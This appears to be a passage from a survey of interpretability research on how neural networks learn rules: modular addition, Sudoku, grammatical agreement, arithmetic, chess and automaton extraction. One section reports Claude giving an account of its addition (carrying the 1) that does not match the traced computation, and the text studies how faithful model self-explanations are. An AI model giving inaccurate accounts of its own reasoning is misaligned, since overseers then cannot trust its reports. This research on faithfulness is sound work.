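### The Clock and the Pizza

The formulas in step 2 multiply waves in $a$ by waves in $b$. Attention can do this because it multiplies a value from one position by a proportion that depends on other positions. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the proportions can't vary. They trained two networks to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention proportions. Both learned the task, but their internals seemed to fit different algorithms. The researchers call the algorithm described above the Clock and the other the Pizza.

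The Pizza averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The average lies inside the circle, at

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\cdot\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

The averages of all pairs with the same answer therefore lie on one line through the centre. On the 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 gives 1 o'clock, which is at 30°, and the average of 10 and 3 lies at half that angle, 15°. The average of 12 and 1 is also at 15° but further out, and the average of 5 and 8 is on the same line on the other side of the centre.

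The network still has to double the angle and treat the two halves of the line alike. Absolute values do both, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. They are also easy for neurons to compute, since $|x| = \max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$. The final score for $c$ is roughly

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The algorithm fails on a circle where the two numbers are opposite each other, because the first factor is then zero. On a clock, the average of 9 and 3 is at the centre, and so is the average of 10 and 4, although the answers are 12 and 2. The network compensates by using several circles with different frequencies, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another.

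From outside, the networks can't be told apart by their answers, so Zhong and colleagues measured other properties.

| Measure | Constant attention (Pizza) | Ordinary attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| How similarly the scores respond to small changes in the two embeddings | 99% | 33% |
| "Distance irrelevance" (low if the right answer's score depends on $a-b$) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy using only three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

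When the researchers left only one circle in the first network, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. They also trained networks with attention partway between constant and ordinary. The networks switched from Pizza to Clock as attention became stronger, and wider networks switched at stronger attention than narrower ones.

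Many networks fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the study of these networks' algorithms to future work.

### One algorithm after all?

Later work has revised Nanda and colleagues' account of individual neurons, which described most of them with formulas that include products of waves. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) examined the weighted sum that enters each neuron's nonlinear function. In the first layer, this sum is usually just one wave in $a$ plus one wave in $b$, so the multiplication must come from the nonlinear function.

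He and colleagues show how this works in their network. Suppose a neuron adds $\cos(wa+\varphi)$ and $\cos(wb+\varphi)$ and squares the result, and that its output weight for the answer $c$ is $\cos(wc+2\varphi)$. Squaring the sum produces the product of the two waves, along with other terms. If many neurons share the frequency but have evenly spread values of $\varphi$, the terms that depend on $\varphi$ cancel. Apart from a constant factor, this leaves

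$$\cos^2\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \tfrac12\cos(w(a+b-c)) + \tfrac14\cos(w(2a-c)) + \tfrac14\cos(w(2b-c)).$$

The network therefore also raises the scores of two wrong answers, $2a$ and $2b$. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, these are 3 and 1. Summed over all frequencies, the peak at each of these is half as high as the peak at the right answer, which still scores highest.

He and colleagues trained their network with neurons that replace negative inputs with zero, then swapped in other functions without retraining. Accuracy was perfect when the neurons squared their inputs or took absolute values. It fell to about 4%, no better than guessing, when the neurons cubed their inputs or left them unchanged. This fits the derivation, because those last two functions give opposite outputs for opposite inputs, so the neurons' contributions cancel.

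Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' two networks and examined the inputs to all first-layer neurons that share a frequency. If the Clock network added angles before this point, these inputs should form the rim of a circle. In both networks they formed a filled disc, the shape expected from the Pizza. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, those with one kind of attention were also almost indistinguishable at this stage from those with the other. The paper concludes that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

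This is good evidence against the original description of the Clock, in which attention does the multiplying, but it doesn't show that the two networks are identical. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compare the inputs to the neurons, while Zhong and colleagues' figures of 0.17 and 0.85 describe the output scores. The networks seem to start from the same arrangement but differ in how far they remove the effect of $a-b$. Whether they are two algorithms or two versions of one depends on how much detail counts as part of an algorithm.

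McCracken and colleagues answer this by describing the computation more abstractly. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which says, for example, that a number from 0 to 90 is fixed by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Similarly, neurons of one frequency narrow the answer down to a set of numbers, and several frequencies together leave only one. The sets are usually approximate, because the frequencies seldom divide the modulus exactly. When the researchers used a modulus of 66, where exact sets exist, the networks tended to use the frequencies that produce them.

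This also explains why a few frequencies are enough. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies a simplified network needs, when they are chosen at random, grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, six frequencies are enough with a modulus of 113 for the right answer to lead by a tenth of the maximum score with 90% probability, and eight are enough with a modulus ten times as large.

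Researchers understand less well why training finds these solutions. He and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of their network, that frequencies compete within each neuron and that which one wins depends on the random starting weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that earlier explanations often assume waves, and tries to derive them from statistics of the training examples instead. McCracken and colleagues also found that a one-layer network without attention or a trainable embedding learns all the possible frequencies, while adding either a trainable embedding or another layer reduces this to a handful. They don't know why, or how many neurons each frequency needs.

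### Rows, columns and boxes

A Sudoku is a nine-by-nine grid with some digits filled in. The player must complete it so that every row, every column and each of the nine three-by-three boxes contains each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. The rule therefore applies to 27 groups of cells, and a digit is a candidate for an empty cell only if it is missing from that cell's row, column and box.

In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on records of a program solving 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles. Each record lists the clues, such as "row 1, column 1 is 5", followed by the program's moves. The program first fills cells that have only one candidate (naked singles). It then looks for digits that fit in only one cell of a row, column or box (hidden singles). If it finds neither, it guesses. Special marks in the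 record show where a guess begins and where it has failed. The trained network solved 97.5% of 150,000 new puzzles.

The researchers fitted linear probes to the residual stream at the end of the clues.

| Question | Number of probes | Accuracy at the best layers |
|---|---|---|
| Which digit is in this cell? | 81 | 80% |
| Could this digit still go in this cell? | 729 | 100% |
| Is this digit in this row, column or box? | 243 | 100% |

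The network thus represents the state of the puzzle mainly in terms of the groups in the rule, which are rows, columns and boxes. The probes for candidates support this. Probes for the same digit in two cells of the same row had a cosine similarity of about 0.33, or about 0.65 if the cells also shared a box. For cells that shared no group, the similarity was close to zero. One would expect this if the network builds a cell's candidates from facts about its row, column and box.

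The second row of the table follows from the third by simple arithmetic. Let $R$, $C$ and $B$ be 1 if a digit is already in the cell's row, column and box, and 0 if not. The digit is a candidate exactly when $R+C+B=0$, which a linear probe can check. But these three values don't determine what is in the cell. For the digit 5 and the top left cell, all three are 1 if the cell holds a 5. They are also all 1 if the cell doesn't hold a 5 but there are 5s in row 1, column 5; row 5, column 1; and row 2, column 2.

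The 80% result does not prove that the network fails to represent the contents of the cells. The first linear probes on Othello-GPT also did badly, because they used the wrong labels for the discs. The Sudoku network may also have less need to store the contents, since attention can look up each clue in the list and digits, unlike Othello discs, never change.

### From used digits to a move

To test whether the network uses these facts, Kniazev and Fijalkow took 300 positions and compared each with the position after the next move. If that move puts digit $d$ in a cell, $d$ is then present in the cell's row, column and box. They copied just these three facts into the earlier position:

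$$x' = x + \sum_{S}\left(\hat w_S\cdot x_{\text{next}} - \hat w_S\cdot x\right)\hat w_S,$$

where $\hat w_S$ is the probe's direction for "$d$ is in group $S$", scaled to length one. The network should then stop predicting the move, because the digit appears to be used up. In 99% of cases its top prediction did change.

That figure is fairly weak evidence, because several cells are often open at once and the program fills them in random order. The network therefore spreads its probability over them, and a small change can alter which one ranks first. The edit also changed the top prediction in at least 95% of cases in the earliest layers, before the probes can read these facts well. The size of the effect is better evidence. At layer 4, the edit lowered the move's logit by about 25, from an average of 16.8, compared with a drop of 9 to 15 in the earliest layers. At layers 3 and 4, the new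 top prediction was a valid move on the original board about three quarters of the time, so the edit mostly redirected the network without destroying its ability to predict valid moves.

Attention heads in the middle layers use the facts to favour some moves over others. Many concentrate on one box or on three neighbouring rows or columns. Such a head lowers the scores for placing a digit in its group if the digit is already there, and raises them if it is missing. Kniazev and Fijalkow ablated three of these heads by replacing each one's output with its average.

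| Group the head concentrates on | Change in the logits of illegal moves there | Change in a similar group elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Central box | +0.94 | −0.11 |

Each head enforces the rule in its own group, though the effects are moderate, perhaps because several heads can cover the same group.

The right digit for a naked single already ranks first among the nine for its cell in 98.8% of cases before the last layer's neurons act on the residual stream. The last layer mainly selects which cell to fill. Kniazev and Fijalkow found 91 neurons there that each respond when one particular cell has exactly one candidate left. Ten cells have two such neurons, and the rest have one. An active neuron raises the scores of all nine digits for its cell by almost the same amount, so the leading digit stays ahead.

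To test these neurons, the researchers took 1,000 positions with two naked singles and ablated the neurons for the cell the network was about to fill. The logit of that move fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59. The logit for the other cell rose by 0.66, so the network tended to fill that cell instead.

This last step is a list of cases, with separate neurons for each cell, much like Othello-GPT's detectors. But the list has only 81 entries, because each one covers all nine digits. A list this short is enough because the earlier layers have already applied the rule to whole rows, columns and boxes.

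### Guessing and backtracking

Naked singles are only the easiest part of Sudoku. Kniazev and Fijalkow do not explain how the network finds hidden singles, which requires comparing the cells of a group. They also do not trace how the heads come to concentrate on particular groups, or which input weights let a neuron detect that only one candidate is left. They studied only one size of network.

Other networks that solve Sudokus can be much less orderly. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, examined the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which passes an internal state through the same layers many times before it outputs a whole grid. It solved 55% of a set of extremely hard puzzles, but sometimes failed when only one cell was empty. On such easy puzzles it often found the right answer and then changed it. It had been trained only on very hard puzzles, and adding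 easier versions of them to the training data removed this failure. On hard puzzles, the number of errors typically stayed level for many steps and then dropped suddenly to zero, which Ren and Liu interpret as guessing.

A network that fills the whole grid at once may also produce digits that conflict. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) tested a related network on 1,000 puzzles. In all 469 failures, the network filled the grid but broke the rules of Sudoku, because it chose each cell's digit independently. When an ordinary program searched for a legal grid using only the four digits the network scored highest for each cell, the number of solved puzzles rose from 531 to 754. The network's scores therefore contained useful information about the solution, but the search program had to enforce the rules.

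Kniazev and Fijalkow's network avoids this problem by placing one digit at a time, but its guesses remain unexplained. *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (2025), whose network design they follow, adds 81 positions after the mark for a guess, one for each cell, and trains each to predict that cell's digit. The guess can then depend on all 81 predictions. Kniazev and Fijalkow's vocabulary has no such positions, so their network must choose its guesses in some other way.

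After a failed guess, the digits placed since that guess are still in the list but no longer on the board. To continue correctly, the network also has to ignore them when it works out which digits each row, column and box contains. Kniazev and Fijalkow found that the directions for these facts stay readable throughout the solution, but they averaged their results over all kinds of positions. Running the same probes immediately after failed guesses would show whether the network restores the earlier board.

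## Rules inside language models: grammar, addition and chess

The rules of Othello and Sudoku have no exceptions, and the researchers who trained networks on them controlled every example. Language models learn from text that people wrote for other purposes. Many of the rules in that text have exceptions, writers sometimes break them, and nobody knows exactly how often the training data illustrates any one of them. Decades before today's language models, psychologists and linguists were arguing about whether a network could learn such rules.

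### The past-tense dispute

English speakers form the past tense of most verbs by adding -ed, but some verbs, such as "go" and "sing", are irregular. One explanation is that people apply a rule to the regular verbs and memorise the exceptions. In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland presented an alternative based on a network that learned to turn verb stems into past tenses. The network used the same weights for regular and irregular verbs, and nobody had programmed in a rule about -ed.

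Two years later, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince published a long rebuttal. *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (Kirov and Cotterell, 2018) attributes much of its force to the network's poor results. For example, the network gave "membled" as the past tense of "mail". Pinker and Prince also argued that any neural network would have some of the same shortcomings, as *A Comprehensive Comparison of Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of Inflection* (2022) recounts.

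Kirov and Cotterell later tested that claim with an encoder-decoder, a network that takes in the whole stem before it produces the past tense one symbol at a time. They tested it on real verbs outside its training data. They conclude that such networks overcome most of the objections without simplifying the task. The original network's errors were therefore mostly faults of that network rather than of neural networks in general.

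This did not settle how people form the past tense. Researchers compare networks with people by asking both for the past tense of invented verbs, as Prasada and Pinker did in 1993 with the original network. An invented verb has no dictionary past tense, so a network can do well on real verbs and still differ from people on invented ones. Testing a network on real or invented verbs doesn't show whether it adds -ed with one general computation or with many separate patterns for verbs that sound alike. Researchers have examined the mechanism itself for another rule of English grammar.

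### Agreement with a noun in the way

An English verb in the present tense agrees with its subject, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". A network could get most cases right by matching the verb to the nearest noun, so researchers put a distracting noun between the subject and the verb. "The key to the cabinets" takes "is", although the nearest noun is plural. The distracting noun can also be in a relative clause, as in "the athlete that the managers like", which must be followed by "does", not "do".

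In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tested Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies from throughout training. They used pairs of sentences that differ only in the number of the subject, and a model had to prefer the right verb in both. At first the models preferred the singular verb every time, which would have scored 50% on single sentences but scored below 2% on pairs. The one-billion-weight model, Pythia-1b, reached 99.0% after about 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps. It finished at 94.8%, and all its remaining errors involved a distracting noun whose number differed from the subject's, a kind of mistake people also make.

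Some of the first work on the mechanism used LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a running memory. In 2019 Lakretz and colleagues found individual units in an LSTM that stored the subject's number (singular or plural) until the verb arrived. In transformers, attention can carry the number directly from the subject to the position where the model predicts the verb. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) identified an attention head in Google's Gemma that does this in both English and Spanish.

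In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) looked for complete circuits in Pythia-70M, a much smaller model. They trained sparse autoencoders on its activations and built the circuits from the resulting directions, called features, instead of from neurons. To score a circuit, they replaced everything outside it with average activations and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the behaviour, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. But some of the nodes are error terms for what the autoencoders failed to reconstruct, and removing those from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

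Marks and colleagues interpreted one circuit by hand, for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause. The circuit has two paths. In the first path, features detect the number of the main subject and directly make verbs of the same number more likely. The second path starts the same way, but features that detect the boundaries of phrases and clauses then move the number to the end of the relative clause, where the model uses it to predict the verb. The researchers limited the circuit to 86 nodes to keep it readable, and it accounts for only 21% of the behaviour, much less than the larger circuits do.

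The circuit overlaps considerably with the one for agreement across phrases such as "to the cabinet". It overlaps less with the circuits for sentences with nothing between subject and verb and for verbs inside the relative clause. A grammar book would cover all four cases with one rule.

### Eighteen neurons and one attention head

Yao and colleagues found a much smaller circuit in the fully trained Pythia-1b. Ten neurons are active at the subject, an attention head in layer 13 carries the subject's grammatical number forward, and eight neurons in later layers adjust the verbs' scores. The head carries the number almost entirely along a single direction.

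The ten subject neurons respond strongly to plural nouns, but they respond to singular nouns about as much as to words that aren't nouns. This part of the model therefore computes something closer to "use the singular unless the subject is plural" than to the symmetrical rule in a grammar book. This asymmetry may be related to the models' early preference for the singular.

To test the circuit, the researchers measured the agreement gap, the average of

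$$\ln\frac{p(\text{right verb})}{p(\text{wrong verb})}.$$

On sentences with a prepositional phrase, the gap is 3.48. Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages reduces the gap to 0.76, a 78% reduction that Yao and colleagues call the circuit's necessity. When they instead used activations from the partner sentence, so that a sentence about one key received the activations for several keys, the gap moved to −2.29. A complete switch to the other verb would have given −3.48, so the circuit achieved 83% of the switch, which is its sufficiency.

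| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| With a prepositional phrase ("the key to the cabinet") | 78% | 83% |
| With a relative clause about the subject | 86% | 89% |
| With a relative clause that has its own subject | 76% | 80% |
| With nothing in between | 67% | 78% |
| From Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

Yao and colleagues selected the circuit using only sentences of the first kind, so the other rows are good evidence that it handles agreement in general. The same few neurons serve several sentence structures, whereas Othello-GPT mostly has separate neurons for separate lines. But the circuit is only part of the model's mechanism. A second attention head and some neurons at the preposition also carry grammatical number, and the circuit fails when an adverb follows the phrase. They also chose some of the circuit's neurons by hand.

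The mechanism also changed long after the behaviour had stabilised. Early in training, two heads in the last layer carried the number. By step 18,000, the head in layer 13 had become the most important, and many of the same neurons worked through it. In each of ten smaller models, the set of three most important heads changed between step 2,000 and the end of training. A single network can therefore follow the same rule through different mechanisms at different stages of training.

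### Heuristics or an algorithm for addition

Addition has no exceptions, but a language model has to learn it alongside everything else in its training text. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four models, mainly Llama3-8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Llama3-8B treats every whole number up to 1,000 as one item in its vocabulary, so it produces the answer in a single step and has no separate digits to work through.

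A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where neurons in the second half of the model compute the answer. About 200 neurons in each layer (1.5%) are enough for each of the four operations. Plotting each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers revealed simple patterns in many of them. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to whether a number is even or to the remainder after division by another number.

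None of these patterns determines the answer alone, but together they can narrow it down. If one neuron boosts results from 150 to 180 and another boosts results ending in 8, the leading candidates are 158, 168 and 178. Other neurons can boost 158 above the other two. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and regard it as between memorising sums and using an algorithm.

A program matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one kind of heuristic, though a match required an overlap of only about 60%. Ablating all the neurons matched to one kind of heuristic lowered accuracy on the prompts they should affect from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and lowered it less on other prompts, on average. The researchers also compared 50 prompts that the model answered correctly with 50 that it answered incorrectly. The prompts it answered incorrectly had more matching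 neurons on average, but those neurons added slightly less to the score of the right answer.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a more orderly computation in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. To answer a question such as "what month is six months after August?", the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 in layer 18 and converts 14 to February in later layers. Its activations for the months form a circle, but it does not add around a twelve-month clock as the small networks trained on modular addition do.

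To show this, the researchers took the part of the activations that holds the result in a month question and copied it into an ordinary addition prompt. The model then output the correct sum in over 60% of cases, counting those where it added an extra hundred, such as writing 114 instead of 14. It also did so in 63% of the cases where it had given the wrong month. For example, when asked which month is twenty months after October, the model failed to name June, but the copied activations could still produce the correct sum of 30.

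Most of this work depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer. As the sum increases, their activations rise and fall in cycles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. These waves resemble those in the modular addition networks, but their periods suit decimal numbers. Ablating the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while ablating all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%. Ablating the two neurons with a period of 2 shifted some of the probability to the numbers just above and below the right answer, which have the wrong parity.

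The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron whose activation repeats every ten numbers would look like a heuristic about the last digit if studied alone. Feucht and colleagues also find that neurons with the same period work together, and that the model uses the same small group for sums, months, weekdays and hours. This is stronger evidence for a general computation than a list of heuristics would be. But the researchers only use sums with numbers up to 100, and they don't explain how the model gets from 14 to February.

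The result also depends on the model and its training. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024), however, found that small transformers used some of the same circuits for addition and subtraction. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that, in models trained on addition from scratch, how the input splits numbers into vocabulary items determines whether waves appear. If each number is a single item, several strategies work and the outcome depends on the training procedure.

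### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced individual sums through Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network to approximate the model's neurons with 30 million features that are easier to interpret, and followed which features activate which others. For 36 + 59, the main steps are:

1. Some features represent the approximate size of each number. Others represent its last digit, 6 or 9.
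2. One path combines "about 36" with "about 60" and activates a feature for sums near 92.
3. A parallel path works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Given one number that ends in 6 and one that ends in 9, it activates a feature for sums that end in 5.
4. The two results together favour 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

The estimate in step 2 can be rough, because any number between 90 and 100 is closer to 95 than to 85 or 105. The estimate is of the whole sum, so it already includes the extra ten from 6 + 9 = 15. The schoolbook method would carry that ten to the tens column as a 1, but no step here does so.

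The table entry for 6 + 9 covers only one pair of final digits, but it is active wherever predicting the text requires such a sum, even outside ordinary arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicts the year 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

A similar rough estimate may help with longer sums. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the leftmost digit first, so it needs each carry before it writes the digits to the right. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so the amount that reaches the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives a carry of 1. Wen and colleagues found that the model's activations vary smoothly with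 this amount. They propose that the model estimates the amount with some error and then rounds, so an amount just below a whole number can produce a carry that is one too high. This would explain why so many wrong digits are off by exactly one.

### The rule the model states

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. When they traced how Claude produced 95 in this conversation, they found the same parallel paths. Claude was right that 6 and 9 give a final 5, but the researchers found no carried 1 in the computation.

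The researchers' explanation is that training adjusted Claude's weights until they produced correct sums, whereas Claude learned to describe addition from explanations that people had written. Claude also stated the carrying method only after giving its answer, so it can't have used that statement as an explicit rule to produce the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then they see only a small part of the mechanism. Something resembling a carry could therefore happen elsewhere in the model without appearing in their graph. The graph does show that Claude's reply leaves out a path that contributed to the answer.

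*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) states the general problem that a model explains its answer in a separate computation, which already has the answer as input and isn't guaranteed to use whatever led to it. Reading more explanations can't show whether it does, because a model may use a fact to produce an explanation without mentioning it.

Explanations can still be useful. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), having a model's explanations made other models 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points more accurate at predicting its behaviour. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But an explanation can improve predictions without describing the mechanism. Someone who believed that Claude carries the 1 would correctly predict its answer of 95, and its answer to every other sum it gets right, and would go wrong mainly when predicting its mistakes.

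*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) calls a model's description of its behaviour faithful if it matches that behaviour, and grounded if it arises from the process that produced the behaviour. At step 1,000 of learning a decision task, one model already made fairly good decisions, but the correlation between those decisions and its description of them was only 0.25. By step 3,000 the correlation had risen to 0.83, without any training on self-description. To test for grounding, the paper compares the internal causes of the description with those of the decision. Other such accounts may be right even though Claude's account of addition was mistaken, so each one needs checking against the mechanism.

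### Illegal chess moves

Small chess networks train almost entirely on legal moves, while general-purpose language models also train on rulebooks, commentary and faulty game records, in unknown proportions. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, measured how often general-purpose models produce illegal moves. They gave each model the complete board in a standard one-line text notation and asked for the best move, without providing tools or a list of legal moves. They set every model except one version of GPT-5 to do as little reasoning before answering as its settings allowed.

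The researchers used 500 positions of each of three kinds. The first comes from openings that appear at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The second arises after ten random legal moves by each side and does not appear in the database. For the third, a program placed up to eleven pieces per side, including the king, on random squares. The table gives the percentage of illegal answers.

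| Model | Well-known opening | After random moves | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8 | 82.4 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4 | 28.0 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0 | 21.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0 | 0 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2 | 8.2 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2 | 17.0 | 72.0 |

The GPT results date from autumn 2025, and the Gemini and Claude results from March 2026. Newer models have since replaced all the ones tested, so the table does not show what the best models could do by the end of 2026. The rows are also not exactly comparable. The GPT figures are for moves written as a starting and an ending square, while the Gemini and Claude figures are for moves in ordinary chess notation. In ordinary notation, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was wrong in 33.8% of all positions instead of 29.7%. Claude's 72.0% includes many answers that reached a length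 limit before giving a move. Without those answers, the rate is 54.3%.

Pleiss and colleagues argue that someone who knows the rules should become slower in strange positions but not break the rules more often, though they did not test people on the same boards. They conclude that the models don't apply the rules reliably outside familiar positions. This is fair for the models with little reasoning, but one rule, that a player in check must get out of it, accounts for much of the problem. The player to move is in check in 54% of the positions with randomly placed pieces, compared with 0.4% of the openings. Positions with a check account for 57% to 97% of the illegal moves on the random boards, depending on the model. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made illegal moves in 21.9% of the random positions with a check and 0.9% of the others.

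Small chess networks have trouble with the same rule, and Marosi and Antal could trace the trouble to missing examples because they controlled the training data. Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can run that experiment on GPT-5 or Claude. Checks don't fully explain the errors on the random boards, however. Even when there was no check, every model made more illegal moves on those boards than in positions reached by random play.

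In the positions reached by random moves, none of which is in the database, moderate reasoning reduced GPT-5's illegal moves from 21% to zero. This casts doubt on Pleiss and colleagues' suggestion that reasoning mainly amplifies what a model has memorised. On the random boards, GPT-5 used about 17,000 tokens per position, five times as many as in the openings, and still made mistakes. Reasoning lets a model write down a rule and check a move against it before answering, whereas Claude explained 36 + 59 only after answering. The researchers did not analyse the reasoning, so it is unclear how often GPT-5 checked moves this way.

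In LLM CHESS, a benchmark from 2025, models can request the board and a list of legal moves during a game. A model can play legally by copying a move from the list, so its legal moves, like AlphaZero's, are not evidence that it has learned the rules.

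## Turning a trained network into written rules

A full translation of a network would replace it with written rules that someone could read and run. One way to get such rules is to treat the network as a black box and infer them from its outputs on many inputs. The other is to translate its weights and neurons piece by piece. Rules inferred only from outputs may be complete without showing how the network computes those outputs. Translating the parts can show how, but so far only for small networks or small fractions of large ones.

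### Learning a rule from a network's answers

One of the simplest kinds of written rule is a finite automaton. It has a fixed list of states, reads a string one symbol at a time, and looks up its next state in a table. If it ends in a state marked "accept", the string follows the rule. This automaton accepts strings of 0s and 1s that contain an even number of 1s:

| State | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 | Accept? |
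|---|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | Even | Odd | yes |
| Odd | Odd | Even | no |

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) produces such tables from recurrent networks. Like an automaton, a recurrent network reads a string symbol by symbol, but it keeps a vector of activations instead of a named state. The paper uses L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* needs a "teacher" to answer two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether a particular string is acceptable. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is right and, if not, asks for a string it gets wrong, called a counterexample.

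Suppose a network has learned to accept strings with an even number of 1s. L\* starts with the empty string, which the network accepts because it contains zero 1s, and then adds each symbol in turn. The network accepts 0 and rejects 1. Since the network accepts the empty string but rejects 1, the two must lead to different states. L\* then extends 1 and finds that the network rejects 10 and accepts 11. So the state changes exactly when the next symbol is a 1. After these five membership queries, L\* proposes the automaton above, which has no counterexample.

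Now suppose that the network saw only strings with at most two 1s in training, and that it accepts everything with three or more. It gives the same five answers, so L\* proposes the same automaton. This time 111 is a counterexample, because the automaton rejects it and the network accepts it. L\* had put 11 in the same state as the empty string, but adding a 1 to the empty string gives a string that the network rejects, while adding a 1 to 11 gives one that it accepts. L\* therefore adds a column to its records:

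| String | Does the network accept it? | Does it accept the string with another 1 added? |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no |
| 0 | yes | no |
| 1 | no | yes |
| 10 | no | yes |
| 11 | yes | yes |
| 110 | yes | yes |
| 111 | yes | yes |

Strings with the same answers share a state. The revised automaton has three states, for strings with no 1s, exactly one 1, and two or more 1s, and it rejects only those with exactly one. The network follows this rule, although its designers intended a different one.

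A real network can answer membership queries, but there is no direct way to check whether an automaton matches it on every string. Weiss and colleagues therefore build a second, cruder automaton by sorting the network's activation vectors into groups and treating each group as a state. They trace both automata in parallel until the two disagree about a string, then run the network on that string. If the automaton from L\* is wrong, the string is a counterexample. If the cruder one is wrong, they split one of its groups and start again. Every counterexample is therefore a real disagreement with the network, but the two automata can agree and both be wrong. The method also isn't purely black-box, since it uses the network's activations.

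Extraction works very well when the network has learned a simple rule. Weiss and colleagues recovered the correct automaton for seven standard test languages in under two seconds each. They also recovered exactly the intended automaton from 36 of 54 networks trained on randomly generated languages. An older method, which divides the range of every activation in two, gives 2⁵⁰ possible states for their smallest networks. It often produced more than 60,000 states and still hadn't finished after 1,000 seconds.

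The method also finds mistakes that ordinary testing misses. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The search quickly found that the network accepted 25.net, which has no @ sign. But the automaton that L\* had built after about three minutes had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what this network had learned.

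Some rules are also too long to write as an automaton even when they are short in another form. To check that brackets match, an automaton needs a separate state for every depth of nesting. In Weiss and colleagues' tests on this task, L\* typically learned one more level from each counterexample. An automaton for Othello would need separate states for any two boards that allow different continuations, which would be far more states than anyone could list. The formula for a legal Othello move fits on one line because it can refer to squares and directions, which an automaton can't do.

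### Why a single weight is hard to interpret

A weight connects two places in a network, so a researcher can interpret it only by knowing what both places represent. Often neither represents anything in particular. Othello-GPT represents "D5 is mine" as a direction across all 512 numbers of the residual stream, so no single number has that meaning. Many neurons also seem to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more things than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. If that is right, each weight contributes a little to many computations.

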